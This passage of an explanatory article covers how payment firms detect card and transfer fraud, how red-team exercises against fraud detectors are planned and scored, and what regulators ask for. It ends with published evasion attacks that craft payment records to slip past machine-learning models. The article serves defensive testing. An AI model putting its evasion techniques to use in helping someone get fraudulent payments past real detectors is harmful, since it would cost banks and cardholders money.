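# Red-team exercises for AI fraud detection in payments: adversarial testing, over-flagging and tiered human review

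## How does a payment firm decide that a payment looks fraudulent?

Payment fraud is taking money through a card payment or bank transfer, either without the account holder's permission or by deceiving them into paying. Banks, card issuers and payment processors try to stop it with a fraud detector, a system that uses a machine-learning model, hand-written rules and one or more thresholds to decide what to do with each payment. The model uses what the firm knows about a payment to calculate a fraud score, a number that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. A threshold is a score at which the firm changes how it treats a payment, for instance from approving it to refusing it.

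Some firms test their detectors with a red-team exercise, in which an authorised team acts as the fraudster to find where the detector fails. The team may try an evasion attack, choosing the details of a fraudulent payment so that the model scores it as genuine. A detector can also over-flag, which means that it flags more genuine payments than the fraud it prevents can justify, either overall or in one group of payments.

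Fraud makes up a tiny share of payments, but the total is large. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms, reports UK losses of £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases in 2025 in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

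### A card payment

Suppose a customer buys headphones for £180 from an online shop. When she clicks to pay, the checkout page collects her card number, security code, email address, and billing and delivery addresses, and the connection reveals her device's IP address. The shop's payment processor, the firm that handles its card payments, uses these data to compute the model's inputs, called features. Some features are facts about the payment itself, such as the country that issued the card, while others summarise earlier activity. The firm can infer little from a £180 purchase alone, but much more if it is the sixth attempt within an hour from one IP address, each with a different card.

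Stripe, a large payment processor, lists dozens of these running totals in its documentation page *Supported attributes*. Some count successful payments, payments declined by the issuer or payments blocked by Stripe, for each card, customer or IP address, over the past hour, day or week, or since 2020. Others count the different cards used with one email address, or average the amounts a cardholder has tried to spend. The listed totals cover one merchant's payments, but the model also uses data from Stripe's other merchants.

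Firms do this counting because a payment that is normal for one person can be suspicious for another. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that detectors usually work on such aggregated features because these capture a customer's habits. But habits and frauds change, and what genuine or fraudulent payments look like changes with them. Researchers call this concept drift, and it makes a trained model less accurate over time.

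The model then scores the payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a scale from 0 to 99, on which 65 and above means elevated risk and 75 and above means high risk, unless the merchant changes the settings. Firms use different scales. Worldline, another processor, tells merchants to read its score as a percentage, so a score of 10 means a 10% chance that the payment is fraudulent.

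Hand-written rules run alongside the model. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* let a merchant count how many different card numbers arrive with the same billing postcode within a window of up to 178 minutes, and act when the count reaches a limit. A rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* can request extra authentication, allow the payment, block it or send it to a person for review. An allow rule overrides every other rule and the model's assessment, so a carelessly written one can let fraudulent payments through whatever their score.

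A merchant can write a rule as soon as it learns of an attack, but Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* notes that a rule tuned to last month's attack may miss this month's. A model can pick up combinations of features that no analyst wrote down, but it has to learn them from data. Combining rules and models often works better than using either alone. Stripe gives the example of a merchant that suffers fraud from abroad and blocks every card issued outside the United States, which turns away many honest customers. Blocking only foreign cards with an elevated fraud score turns away far fewer.

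By default, Stripe blocks a payment that scores 75 or more and never sends it to the card network. A payment that scores between 65 and 74 proceeds, but on some of Stripe's plans it also enters a queue for human review. A payment that scores below 65 proceeds without entering the queue. This system uses tiered thresholds, which are two or more thresholds that sort payments into approve, check further and refuse. Stripe supplies the score and the defaults, but the merchant can add rules, and Stripe holds the merchant responsible for the payments it accepts. The screening has to happen while the customer waits at the checkout. Visa, which sells scoring tools to merchants and banks, claims that its screening takes milliseconds.

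Once a payment passes the seller's checks, the merchant's bank sends it through the card network to the issuer, the bank or other firm that gave the customer her card. The issuer makes a separate decision with its own detector. It can compare the headphones with everything else she has bought on that card, in any shop, but it knows less about the order itself. It also has little time. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* gives a business that runs a card programme on Stripe's platform two seconds to approve or decline, after which a default the business chose in advance takes effect. Increase, another platform, allows four seconds in its *Real-time decisions*. These limits apply to the platforms' clients, and a large bank that connects directly to the network may have a different limit.

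The issuer can also ask the payer for extra proof of identity before the payment goes through, which is called step-up authentication. For online card payments, this usually runs over a standard called 3D Secure. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authentications*, the issuer can approve without a challenge, decline without a challenge, or challenge the cardholder. The company Increase allows two seconds for that choice, but the challenge itself, often a one-time passcode or a tap in a banking app, takes as long as the customer takes. Merchants have a reason to request 3D Secure because liability for a fraudulent payment typically passes to the issuer once the payer has been authenticated. However, some honest customers give up at the extra step, so merchants also have a reason to use it sparingly.

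Review can be slower once the issuer has approved the payment. Visa's *Authorization framework will be updated to simplify authorization processing time frames* allows at most ten calendar days between the authorisation of an online purchase and clearing, the step in which the merchant submits the payment for settlement. A shop can use that time to examine a doubtful order before shipping it. This review is sequential if staff look only at payments the detector has flagged, and parallel if they judge payments alongside the detector and independently of it, including payments it approved. Even after review, nobody may know whether the payment was fraud until the cardholder disputes it weeks later, a gap called label delay.

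### A bank transfer

Now suppose the same customer uses her banking app to send £900 to a builder. The sending bank alone decides whether to release the money. No merchant's processor screens the payment first, and the sender doesn't have to wait for a second bank's approval, as a shop waits for the card issuer's.

She enters the builder's name, his account number and the amount. The bank adds what it knows about the session, such as whether she is using her usual phone, and computes features from the account's history: whether she has paid this account before, how £900 compares with her usual payments, and how many new payees she has added this week. It may know very little about the builder, because his account is at another bank. Name checks fill part of that gap. Britain's confirmation of payee service and its EU counterpart, verification of payee, show the customer before she pays whether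 the name she typed matches the account.

From there, the process resembles the one for card payments. A model scores the transfer and the bank applies rules. The bank then releases the money, shows a warning, asks for authentication, holds the payment to ask questions, or refuses it. The EBA and ECB report that European banks use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, for about 77% of electronic credit transfers by value.

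The time available for checks depends on the kind of transfer. A traditional transfer can leave time to phone the customer. An instant transfer reaches the payee within seconds, so the bank must finish its checks before it releases the money, without the ten days that the shop has afterwards. Instant transfers made up close to 16% of euro credit transfers by number at the end of 2024, and EU law has since required most payment providers in the euro area to offer them. It is less clear whether speed itself attracts fraud. In the EBA and ECB's sample, the number of fraudulent instant transfers grew by 175% over three years, while the number of all instant transfers grew by 98%. But the value of the fraudulent transfers grew more slowly than the value of all instant transfers.

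Customers also bear a larger share of the loss when a firm wrongly approves a credit transfer than when it wrongly approves a card payment. In the European data for 2024, they bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, compared with 38% for cards.

### Stolen cards and deceived payers

The two payments tend to involve different types of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, usually with a stolen card, stolen card details or a hijacked account. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim makes the payment after a fraudster deceives them about who is receiving the money or what it is for.

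UK Finance counted 3.81 million unauthorised fraud cases in 2025, with losses of £703 million, and 248,070 authorised cases, with losses of £576 million. The average loss was roughly £180 per unauthorised case and £2,300 per authorised case. In the European figures, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

APP fraud is harder to see in the data because most of the signs of a thief are missing. A thief with stolen card details tends to use an unfamiliar device, enter a delivery address the customer has never used, or make a burst of attempts. The victim of a scam logs in from her own phone, at home, with her own password. Step-up authentication does not help much either, since it only checks whether she is the real customer. The EBA (2025) said when it announced the European figures that strong authentication remains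 effective against the frauds it was designed for, but that the manipulation of payers will need new measures.

The amount is a weak clue as well. The average fraudulent credit transfer in the European data was €2,155, less than half the average for all credit transfers. (Company payments pull the general average up, so this comparison says little about how a fraudulent transfer looks on a private person's account.)

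Some types of APP fraud are easier to detect than others. UK Finance separates malicious redirection from malicious payee fraud. In a redirection, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or bank, but the money goes to an impostor's account. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the person the victim chose, and that person is the fraudster. A name check can expose a redirection, and redirection's share of all APP losses has fallen from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter. The check doesn't help against a malicious payee, because the name matches. An investor who trusts the scheme is also likely to click through the warnings. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look ordinary, and by the time the sums grow, the account has a history of paying that person. Losses to malicious payees rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million, although some of those scams began well before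 then, since victims can take years to realise what has happened.

Deception also occurs outside APP fraud. UK Finance describes criminals who talk cardholders into giving up one-time passcodes, then use the codes to make purchases or load the card into a digital wallet. UK Finance counts this as unauthorised fraud, and the payment can still pass step-up authentication.

### Counting hits and false alarms

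A firm needs at least three measures to describe how well a detector works. They can be defined with an invented example in which a firm handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are genuine.

- Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the detector flags. With a recall of 80%, it flags 800 frauds and misses 200.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the detector flags. At 0.5%, it flags 4,995 genuine payments.
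- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 800 out of 5,795, or about 13.8%.

This detector catches four in five frauds and leaves 99.5% of honest customers alone, yet about six of every seven payments it flags are genuine. The thresholds determine what happens to those 4,995 customers. Some have to enter a passcode or wait for a reviewer. Others have their payments refused. A genuine payment refused as suspected fraud is called a false decline.

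Accuracy, the share of all payments that the detector classifies correctly, is a misleading measure here because a detector that flags nothing would score higher. The firm's detector classifies 800 frauds and 994,005 genuine payments correctly, for an accuracy of 99.48%. A detector that flags nothing would miss every fraud but classify all 999,000 genuine payments correctly, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

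Rare fraud is what drags precision down. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the term for genuine payments dominates the denominator even if *f* is small. The example's rate of one fraud per thousand payments is high compared with reported rates. The table keeps the same invented detector but replaces the example's fraud rate with the 2024 rates reported by the EBA and ECB, measured by number of payments.

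| Payments | Frauds per million | Frauds flagged | Genuine payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| Remote card payments (0.068%) | 680 | 544 | 4,997 | 9.8% |
| All card payments (0.015%) | 150 | 120 | 4,999 | 2.3% |
| Credit transfers (0.002%) | 20 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.3% |

For credit transfers, the detector would flag more than 300 genuine payments for each fraud it caught. To get back to 13.8% precision at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of what it was. The official fraud rates make the detector's task look somewhat harder than it is, because they exclude fraud that existing detectors stopped. UK Finance estimates that the industry prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, so attempted fraud is probably several times more common than the published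 rates suggest, though still very rare.

A firm can catch more fraud by lowering the threshold, but it will also flag more genuine payments. The detector still flags everything it flagged before, plus the payments that score between the old and new thresholds. These include both fraudulent and genuine payments, because their scores overlap. Suppose a lower threshold in the invented example raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 1.5%. The detector now flags 900 frauds and 14,985 genuine payments, so precision drops to 5.7%. The firm catches 100 more frauds but flags 9,990 more genuine payments. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a missed fraud and a false alarm each cost.

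The false positive rate is also harder to measure in real payments than its definition suggests, because when a firm blocks a payment, it can't see whether that payment would have turned out to be genuine. Stripe gives merchants only an estimated false positive rate for their block rules, based on experiments across its network.

An overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate among some payments. Suppose that 10,000 of the genuine payments in the example travel along one corridor, a pair of sending and receiving countries, and that the detector flags 5% of them. That corridor carries 1% of the payments but produces 500 false alarms, 10% of the total, while the firm's overall false positive rate is still 0.5%.

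## How is a red-team exercise against a fraud detector run, and who asks for one?

A firm usually calculates its fraud detector's recall and false positive rate from past payments. Those records contain only the frauds that criminals tried and somebody later recognised, so the firm can't use them to tell how the detector would perform against a fraudster who studies it and tries to evade it. A red-team exercise is meant to test this. The team can attack the model with crafted inputs, attempt controlled fraud on the live system, or replay simulated fraud through a copy of the detector.

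### Crafted inputs, live fraud and replay

In a crafted-input test, the team tries evasion attacks on the model alone, changing a payment's details by hand or with an attack algorithm until the fraud score drops below the threshold. HiddenLayer (2024), a company that sells security for AI systems, describes a test of this kind for a financial services firm. Its team looked for the features that an attacker could influence, then tried to turn a "fraudulent" classification into a "legitimate" one by changing as few features as possible, which reduces how much a fraudster would have to control.

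Once the team has access to the model, a computer can try thousands of variations of an input with little computing time. However, a fraudster can control some of the model's features only indirectly. He can choose the amount of a payment, but to change the cardholder's average spending over the past week he would have to make other payments, which the detector would also score. If no real sequence of payments could produce a crafted input, the model's mistake on it may not matter in practice. The test also leaves out the hand-written rules, step-up authentication and the staff who review payments.

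In a live test, the team tries to commit fraud against the real system, using accounts and money that it controls. For example, it might persuade a call-centre agent to change the phone number on an account, then use the new number to approve a transfer. Neovera, which sells live tests to banks, says on its product page *Fraud Red Team* that results from a test environment don't hold in production, because thresholds, models and people behave differently there. Neovera has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible, at least for the human parts of the system. Live tests are expensive because each attempt needs a funded account and somebody's time, so the samples are small.

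In a replay, the team writes simulated frauds, mixes them with records of past payments and runs both through a copy of the detector. No money moves, and the firm can compare the current version with a repaired one on the same payments. The closest public account is CleverX's *Strengthening fraud defenses with 28% better attack detection*, in which a company that recruits expert panels describes its work for a US payment processor. The panel designed synthetic fraud patterns, account takeovers and chains of money-laundering transfers, although CleverX doesn't mention a copy of the detector. A replay's realism depends on how accurate its designers' beliefs about fraudsters are. It also leaves out customers who might fail a passcode check and reviewers who might become suspicious, unless the team simulates them too.

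A firm could sensibly use the cheaper methods to search for weaknesses, then make a few live attempts to check whether a fraudster could exploit what the team found.

### Penetration tests and model validation

Many banks pay for penetration tests, in which security specialists look for technical flaws in networks and software. A fraudster who buys stolen card details and enters them at an ordinary checkout doesn't need one of these flaws. Neovera also distinguishes penetration tests from fraud red-team exercises, and says that most of its clients run both.

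Model validation is closer to a red-team exercise. In the process described in the Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, people who did not build the model and do not own or use it check its data, assumptions, design and performance. They do this before and after the firm deploys it, and again when something changes.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example about card fraud in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In the example, a firm has built a machine-learning model that produces fewer false positives and false negatives than its predecessor. The firm then tests where the model stops working well, whether it performs on data it wasn't trained on, and whether it discriminates against some consumers.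 The firm also watches for changes in how fraudsters behave.

All of that is useful, but nobody in the example tries to beat the model. The historical frauds in a validation set come from criminals who were trying to get past whichever detector the firm used at the time. Validation isn't strictly separate from red-teaming, though. The FSB lists red-teaming as one possible part of ongoing testing, and the RBI's draft asked firms to test AI models under manipulation and adversarial conditions.

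### Planning the exercise

A live test begins with written permission, since without it the testers would be committing the offences they imitate. The permission names the accounts, channels, dates and maximum amounts. A bank can only give permission for its own systems, so if a test payment would also pass through other firms' systems, the team has to get those firms' consent or keep both ends of the payment inside the bank.

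Neovera says it agrees the terms with the client's fraud, legal and risk teams before a test begins. The terms include kill criteria (conditions under which the testers stop at once) and a list of whom to call if something goes wrong. The client also decides who knows about the test. Neovera offers blind tests of call centres, in which the agents have no warning, and says these often uncover the largest gaps.

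Test payments can also contaminate the detector. If nobody marks them as tests, the next version of the model may learn from them as if they were real fraud. A burst of test attempts can raise the running totals for an IP address that real customers share.

The team then has to decide how much its imaginary fraudster knows. An outsider sees only whether each payment goes through. A fraudster with a corrupt employee's help might know the rules and thresholds, or even have a copy of the model. Many real attackers probably fall in between, because some details are public. Stripe publishes its default thresholds, and PayPal publishes the longest window over which its card-counting rule can run.

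A success rate is hard to interpret without stating how much the attacker is assumed to know. CleverX's experts had access to sanitised fraud data within three days and spent the first two weeks analysing the client's detection rules and past fraud patterns. Their results would therefore describe a well-informed attacker, and one without this knowledge would probably do worse.

The next step is to write scenarios that state what the fraudster wants, what he starts with, which route he takes and when he gives up. Neovera builds its scenarios by combining a product, a channel, a stage in the customer's relationship with the bank and a method of attack, such as a spoofed device, a false location or remote access to the customer's computer. It combines them because a fraudster can exploit the gaps between controls. For example, the call centre may follow its procedure when it changes a phone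 number, and the app may follow its own when it accepts a transfer a week later, yet the fraud succeeds because nobody connects the two events.

Authorised push payment fraud needs a different set-up, because the real customer makes the payment. A member of staff can play the victim, logging in from her own phone, passing authentication and sending the money as instructed by a colleague posing as an investment adviser. This tests whether the detector flags the payment as unusual. It can't test whether a warning would have changed a real victim's mind, because the staff member knows the scam is staged.

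The team should define success and fix the number of attempts in each scenario before the exercise starts. The FSB gives similar advice about AI testing in general, saying it is usually better to set performance thresholds in advance than to decide what counts as adequate after seeing the results.

Finally, the team needs a matched set of unusual but genuine payments. If the team counted only successful attacks, a bank could get an excellent result by refusing every payment that looks odd. So for each scenario, it picks genuine payments that show the same signs as the test frauds. If the test frauds involve a new phone and a new payee, the matched set should include payments from customers who bought a phone and then paid a builder for the first time. If the test frauds go abroad, the set should include payments to relatives in the same countries.

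The firm has to be fairly sure that the payments in this set are genuine, so it should choose ones old enough for any disputes to have arrived. The set must also include some payments that the detector flagged and the customer later confirmed. If it contained only payments that the detector approved, the current detector would flag none of them, and any repair could only look worse. Payments that the firm refused outright will still be missing, because their outcome is unknown.

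### Running and scoring it

The team logs the time, account, amount and outcome of every attempt. When it can, it also logs which control stopped the attempt. Attempts can affect each other. If the bank blacklists a phone after the third attempt, ten more failures from the same phone add almost no information. The team can reduce this problem by spreading attempts across accounts and devices and running the scenarios in a random order.

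Four measures cover most of what the firm needs to know.

- The share of attempts that succeed. In a live test, success might mean that the money reaches an account the fraudster could empty. In a crafted-input test it only means that the score fell below the threshold, so the firm shouldn't compare the two percentages directly.
- The money lost before detection. The team controls the receiving accounts, so the firm gets the money back, but the total shows what a criminal could have taken. It depends on how the team funded the accounts: an account that holds £2,000 can't lose £20,000.
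- The time to detection, counted from the first fraudulent payment until the firm recognises the fraud.
- The share of the matched genuine payments that the detector flags. It helps to record what each customer would have faced as well, since entering a passcode is a much smaller nuisance than a refusal.

Time to detection is easy to miscalculate because the firm may never notice some of the frauds. Suppose 15 attempts succeed and the firm notices nine of them before the exercise ends. The average over those nine leaves out the six worst cases. The median over all 15 is safer because it is the eighth-shortest detection time, which the firm knows even though six frauds are still undetected.

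The firm then fixes what it can. It might write a new rule, retrain the model with the test frauds included, lower a threshold, or change the questions that call-centre staff ask.

A retest that only repeats the old attacks is too easy to pass. Suppose the team got its money out by paying five new payees in one afternoon, and the bank responds with a rule that blocks the fourth new payee in a day. The old attack now fails, but a fraudster would soon work out the limit and pay three new payees a day instead. The testers therefore need time to probe the repaired detector and change their methods. They should also repeat the old attacks to check that the repair works as intended, and report those results separately. The matched genuine payments go through the detector again too, to show whether the repaired detector flags more of them.

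The RBI's FREE-AI committee recommends that firms run a new exercise before every major model update and whenever they discover a vulnerability. Neovera sells its tests as a continuing programme because fraud methods change within weeks.

### What 60 attempts can show

An invented example shows how much a firm can learn from a small exercise. A bank's red team makes 60 attempts before a repair to the detector and 60 after it. The team has the same time and information in each round, but adapts its methods in the second. The bank also runs 400 matched genuine payments through both versions of the detector.

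| Invented results | Before repair | After repair | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts that succeed | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | down 15 points (2 to 28) |
| Matched genuine payments flagged | 20 of 400 (5%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | up 7 points (4 to 10) |

The intervals allow for chance. If the same team repeated the exercise under the same conditions, it wouldn't get exactly 15 successes again. For a single success rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice with small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

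[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives about 16 to 37% before the repair and 5 to 20% after it. The two intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't settle whether the success rate fell. For that, the bank needs an interval for the difference. The usual approximation is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/60 + 0.10 × 0.90/60) = 0.15 ± 0.133,

which runs from about 2 to 28 points. (Newcombe's method, which builds on the Wilson limits and copes better with small samples, gives about 1 to 28.) So the repair probably helped, but the bank has little idea how much. To estimate the same drop to within five points either way, it would need roughly 430 attempts in each round. A replay can easily supply that many, but a live test would find it expensive.

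Even if none of the 60 attempts succeeded after the repair, some doubt would remain, because the Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 0 to 6%.

Sixty attempts is a realistic number. On another page about its service, Neovera reports 1,754 tests in 2025 and 31 financial institutions tested. If both counts cover the same year, the average is about 57 tests per institution. Neovera also lists 101 attack scenarios, so an average client would get less than one test per scenario. That may be enough to find holes, since one success proves that a hole exists, but it is too few to estimate how often each attack works.

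The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the 60 attempts consist of six methods tried ten times each. If a method works once, it will probably work again, so the ten attempts provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per method and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts that use the same method. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the interval around the 25% success rate widens to about 8 to 55%. The bank would generally learn more from trying more methods a few times each than from repeating the same six.

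The success rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a detector than for predicting losses. The team chose scenarios that looked promising or dangerous, while real fraudsters choose theirs for other reasons and in other proportions, so none of these intervals estimates the share of real frauds that would succeed.

The result for genuine payments is more precise, partly because the sample is larger and partly because the bank scored the same 400 payments twice. Suppose the repaired detector flags 30 payments that the old one passed, and passes two that the old one flagged. False alarms then rise by 28, or 7 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 10. If payments like these make up 2% of the million payments at the invented firm in the previous section, the repair would create about 1,400 false alarms in addition to the existing 4,995. Readers would not see this increase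 in a report that gave only the fall in successful attacks.

### What has been published about real exercises

Most public accounts of real exercises come from the companies that sell them, and they contain very few results. HiddenLayer's case study is among the clearer ones about the aims of an exercise. The unnamed client, which had more than 50 million users and handled more than 5 billion transactions a year, wanted to know how criminals could get past its models. HiddenLayer says such attacks could have cost the client millions of dollars a year. The client received a prioritised list of exploits.

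HiddenLayer doesn't report how many exploits the list contained, what share of its crafted inputs fooled the models, or what happened after any repair. It says the client's security improved without extra friction for customers, but not how many genuine payments were flagged. Much of the case study is about HiddenLayer's own product for monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. The case study is good evidence that a large firm commissioned such an exercise, but its evidence about how vulnerable the firm was or whether the exercise helped is weak.

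CleverX says that 14 fraud experts helped its client, a processor that handles over $12 billion in transactions a year, improve attack detection by 28%. The work took eight weeks, including four weeks of increasingly sophisticated attacks and then two weeks of repairs and retesting.

The 28% is difficult to use because CleverX gives neither a starting point nor a sample size. If the detector caught half of the test frauds at first, a relative improvement of 28% would take it to 64%, while an improvement of 28 percentage points would take it to 78%. If it caught only a tenth at first, the results would be 12.8% and 38%. CleverX also doesn't say whether the retest used new attacks or the ones that the repairs had been designed to stop. It claims that the processor maintained its approval rates and reduced friction for honest customers, but gives no figures. Those figures matter because a firm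 could report a similar gain in detection simply by lowering its threshold for flagging payments.

Neovera publishes counts of its tests but no success rates. It says it serves more than 25 of the world's 100 largest banks. If that is right, live fraud testing is fairly common among large banks, and the results mostly stay private. Banks have a good reason to keep them private, because a detailed report of which attacks worked would help criminals. They could still, without revealing the methods, publish the number of attempts, what the attacker was assumed to know, the success rates before and after repair, and the effect on genuine payments.

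### What authorities ask for

The most specific advice on how often to test comes from India. In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published FREE-AI, a framework for the responsible use of AI in finance. It recommends that firms run red-team exercises at least every six months on medium-risk and high-risk AI applications, and at least before deployment on low-risk ones. Model updates, newly discovered vulnerabilities, and changes in the operating environment or in regulation should also trigger an exercise.

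The committee's indicative list puts fraud detection in the medium-risk group, where AI gives preliminary assistance. Systems that make financial decisions or move customers' money autonomously are high-risk. A detector that refuses payments without human involvement might also be high-risk, but the minimum frequency is once every six months in either case.

The committee wants firms to document their findings and repairs, and to give auditors and supervisors access to both. As an incentive, it says that if an AI system fails for the first time at a firm that has followed safeguards such as red-teaming, audits and incident reporting, the supervisor should normally let the firm correct the problem before taking full action against it. The firm would still have to compensate customers, and the leniency would not cover gross negligence or repeated failures.

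The RBI has so far turned these recommendations into only a looser set of expectations. It issued the draft guidance on model risk on 24 June 2026 for banks, finance companies, several other kinds of lender and credit information companies (RBI, 2026), and the final version on 3 December. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI describes the guidance as "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no date by which firms must apply it. It also declined to prescribe uniform validation standards. The six-month interval therefore remains a committee's recommendation. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that further AI requirements may follow, but that the RBI has given no timetable.

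Many banks buy their models from outside suppliers and can't inspect them. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that under the final guidance these banks may validate a model by other means, including testing its outputs against set benchmarks and checking how stable and robust they are. The bank remains responsible for the results. A red-team exercise on a fraud detector suits this situation well, because a team playing an outsider doesn't need to see inside the model.

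The RBI's definition of a model now excludes deterministic, rule-based systems that don't rely on statistical or similar techniques. Mint notes that firms must still apply suitable risk management to these systems where they are important to the business. A bank that tested only what counts as a model could miss a badly written allow rule.

The FSB's document of June 2026 is broader and has no legal force. It is a consultation, with comments due by 22 July 2026, and it offers 12 sound practices that financial firms can choose from. It suggests that firms assign staff to try to "break" an AI system as part of performance testing, and that they include AI in scenario tests and joint exercises on cyber risk. It also describes a scenario library for the UK financial sector that now includes a criminal who uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and make unauthorised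 transactions. The FSB is more cautious about adding AI to threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of known attackers. It says the ethical, legal and practical questions need more work first.

In Singapore, the guidance comes from MindForge, an industry project led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*, reports that the project released its toolkit on 20 March 2026, after work by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The toolkit consists of an executive handbook, a 173-page operational handbook and case studies. The law firm Linklaters lists the executive handbook's 17 considerations, which include thorough testing before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards. The handbook is meant to support MAS's own guidelines on AI risk. Linklaters described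 those guidelines as still "proposed" in its review of the handbook, which it wrote before the other two documents came out.

OCC (2026), a framework from the regulator of US national banks, sets out how examiners should assess banks' use of advanced AI in areas that include payments and fraud detection, and testing is one of its components. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article for internal auditors, reports that three US agencies replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, but that exclusion shouldn't affect a conventional model that only calculates fraud scores.

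The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats fraud detection more lightly than India's committee does. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems must resist attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to make a model err. A payment firm's fraud detector isn't subject to that requirement just because it detects fraud, but it could be if it also did something else on the list, such as certain kinds of biometric identification.

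## Which attacks get past a machine-learning fraud detector in published tests?

Academic researchers publish success rates for evasion attacks, but companies that sell red-team exercises rarely do. In the academic tests, the share of crafted payments that got past the model ranged from a small minority to all of them. The results depend on which features the attacker can set, how much the attacker knows about the victim and the model, and the type of model. Most of these tests used stored data and simplified detectors. One team attacked a live production system, and 6 of its 44 crafted transactions passed.

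### Why attacks on image classifiers transfer poorly

Researchers designed most evasion attacks for image classifiers. The attacker might alter pixels in a photograph of a panda until the model labels it a gibbon. He can change any pixel and try thousands of versions on the model. His main constraint is that the change must be too small for a person to notice.

A fraudster has much less control over the model's inputs than someone attacking an image classifier. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts a payment's features into three groups. The fraudster controls some features, such as the amount. He knows others but can't change them, such as the stolen card's type. He can't see the rest, such as how much the cardholder spent last month. Many image attacks require the attacker to know every feature, so they don't work when some are hidden.

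Running totals are another obstacle, because an attack designed for images may set them to values that no sequence of payments could produce, such as five payments in the past day but only three in the past month (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, 2020).

Trial and error is also harder against a fraud detector than against an image classifier. A common type of image attack finds one input that the model misclassifies, then probes the model repeatedly to find a similar input closer to the original. For a fraudster, each probe is a real payment attempt, and a refusal can mean losing the card. An approval is not a reliable sign of success either, because an investigator may still block the card later, as Lunghi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. The firm also updates its model to keep up with changing payment patterns (concept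 drift), so a method that worked last month may stop working. A fraudster with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card once, but how many he would need in practice is an open question.

Fraudsters have one advantage over people who attack image classifiers, in that they usually don't need to fool a person. Investigators look at only a small share of payments, mostly ones the detector has flagged. A payment with a low enough fraud score can look very odd and still go through without anyone seeing it.

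### Changing the fields of a record

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three image attacks to records made up of separate fields. Their detailed results come from 1,000 German loan applications rather than payments. They treated the 300 rejected applications as fraudulent, trained a model on part of the data, and attacked the 82 rejected applications in the test set that the model had correctly flagged.

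The original attacks failed every time because they used the wrong threshold. Image attack software typically treats a score below 0.5 as a success. When fraud is rare, most scores are low, so firms set the threshold much lower. In this test it was 0.192, so the detector still flagged an application with a score of 0.4, which the software counted as a success. Once the researchers set the software to the detector's threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

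Many of these successful attacks produced impossible records. In one attack, 87% of the altered values were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field with a value between yes and no. The researchers therefore made the software correct such values at each step and barred it from changing fields an applicant can't edit, such as age and credit history. The success rate remained 100%. In one case, changing a single field about the applicant's current account reduced the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

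Cartella's team also wanted the altered records to get past human reviewers, so they made the software avoid fields that staff would probably check. For one of the attacks, this cut changes to those fields from 592 to 214. Avoiding these fields could help the attacker if a payment ends up in a review queue, but it doesn't help if the payment scores low enough for automatic approval.

The test on a live system is more informative about real fraud, although Cartella and colleagues give few details for confidentiality reasons. They built a surrogate, their own imitation of the target model, and used it to craft 44 fraudulent transactions. The production model scored 35 of them lower than the original versions but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 27%. The gap between the two tests' results, 100% and 13.6%, probably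 reflects, at least in part, how much harder it is to attack a model through an imitation of it. The tests also used different data, so the gap doesn't measure that difficulty precisely.

### Using a victim's payment history

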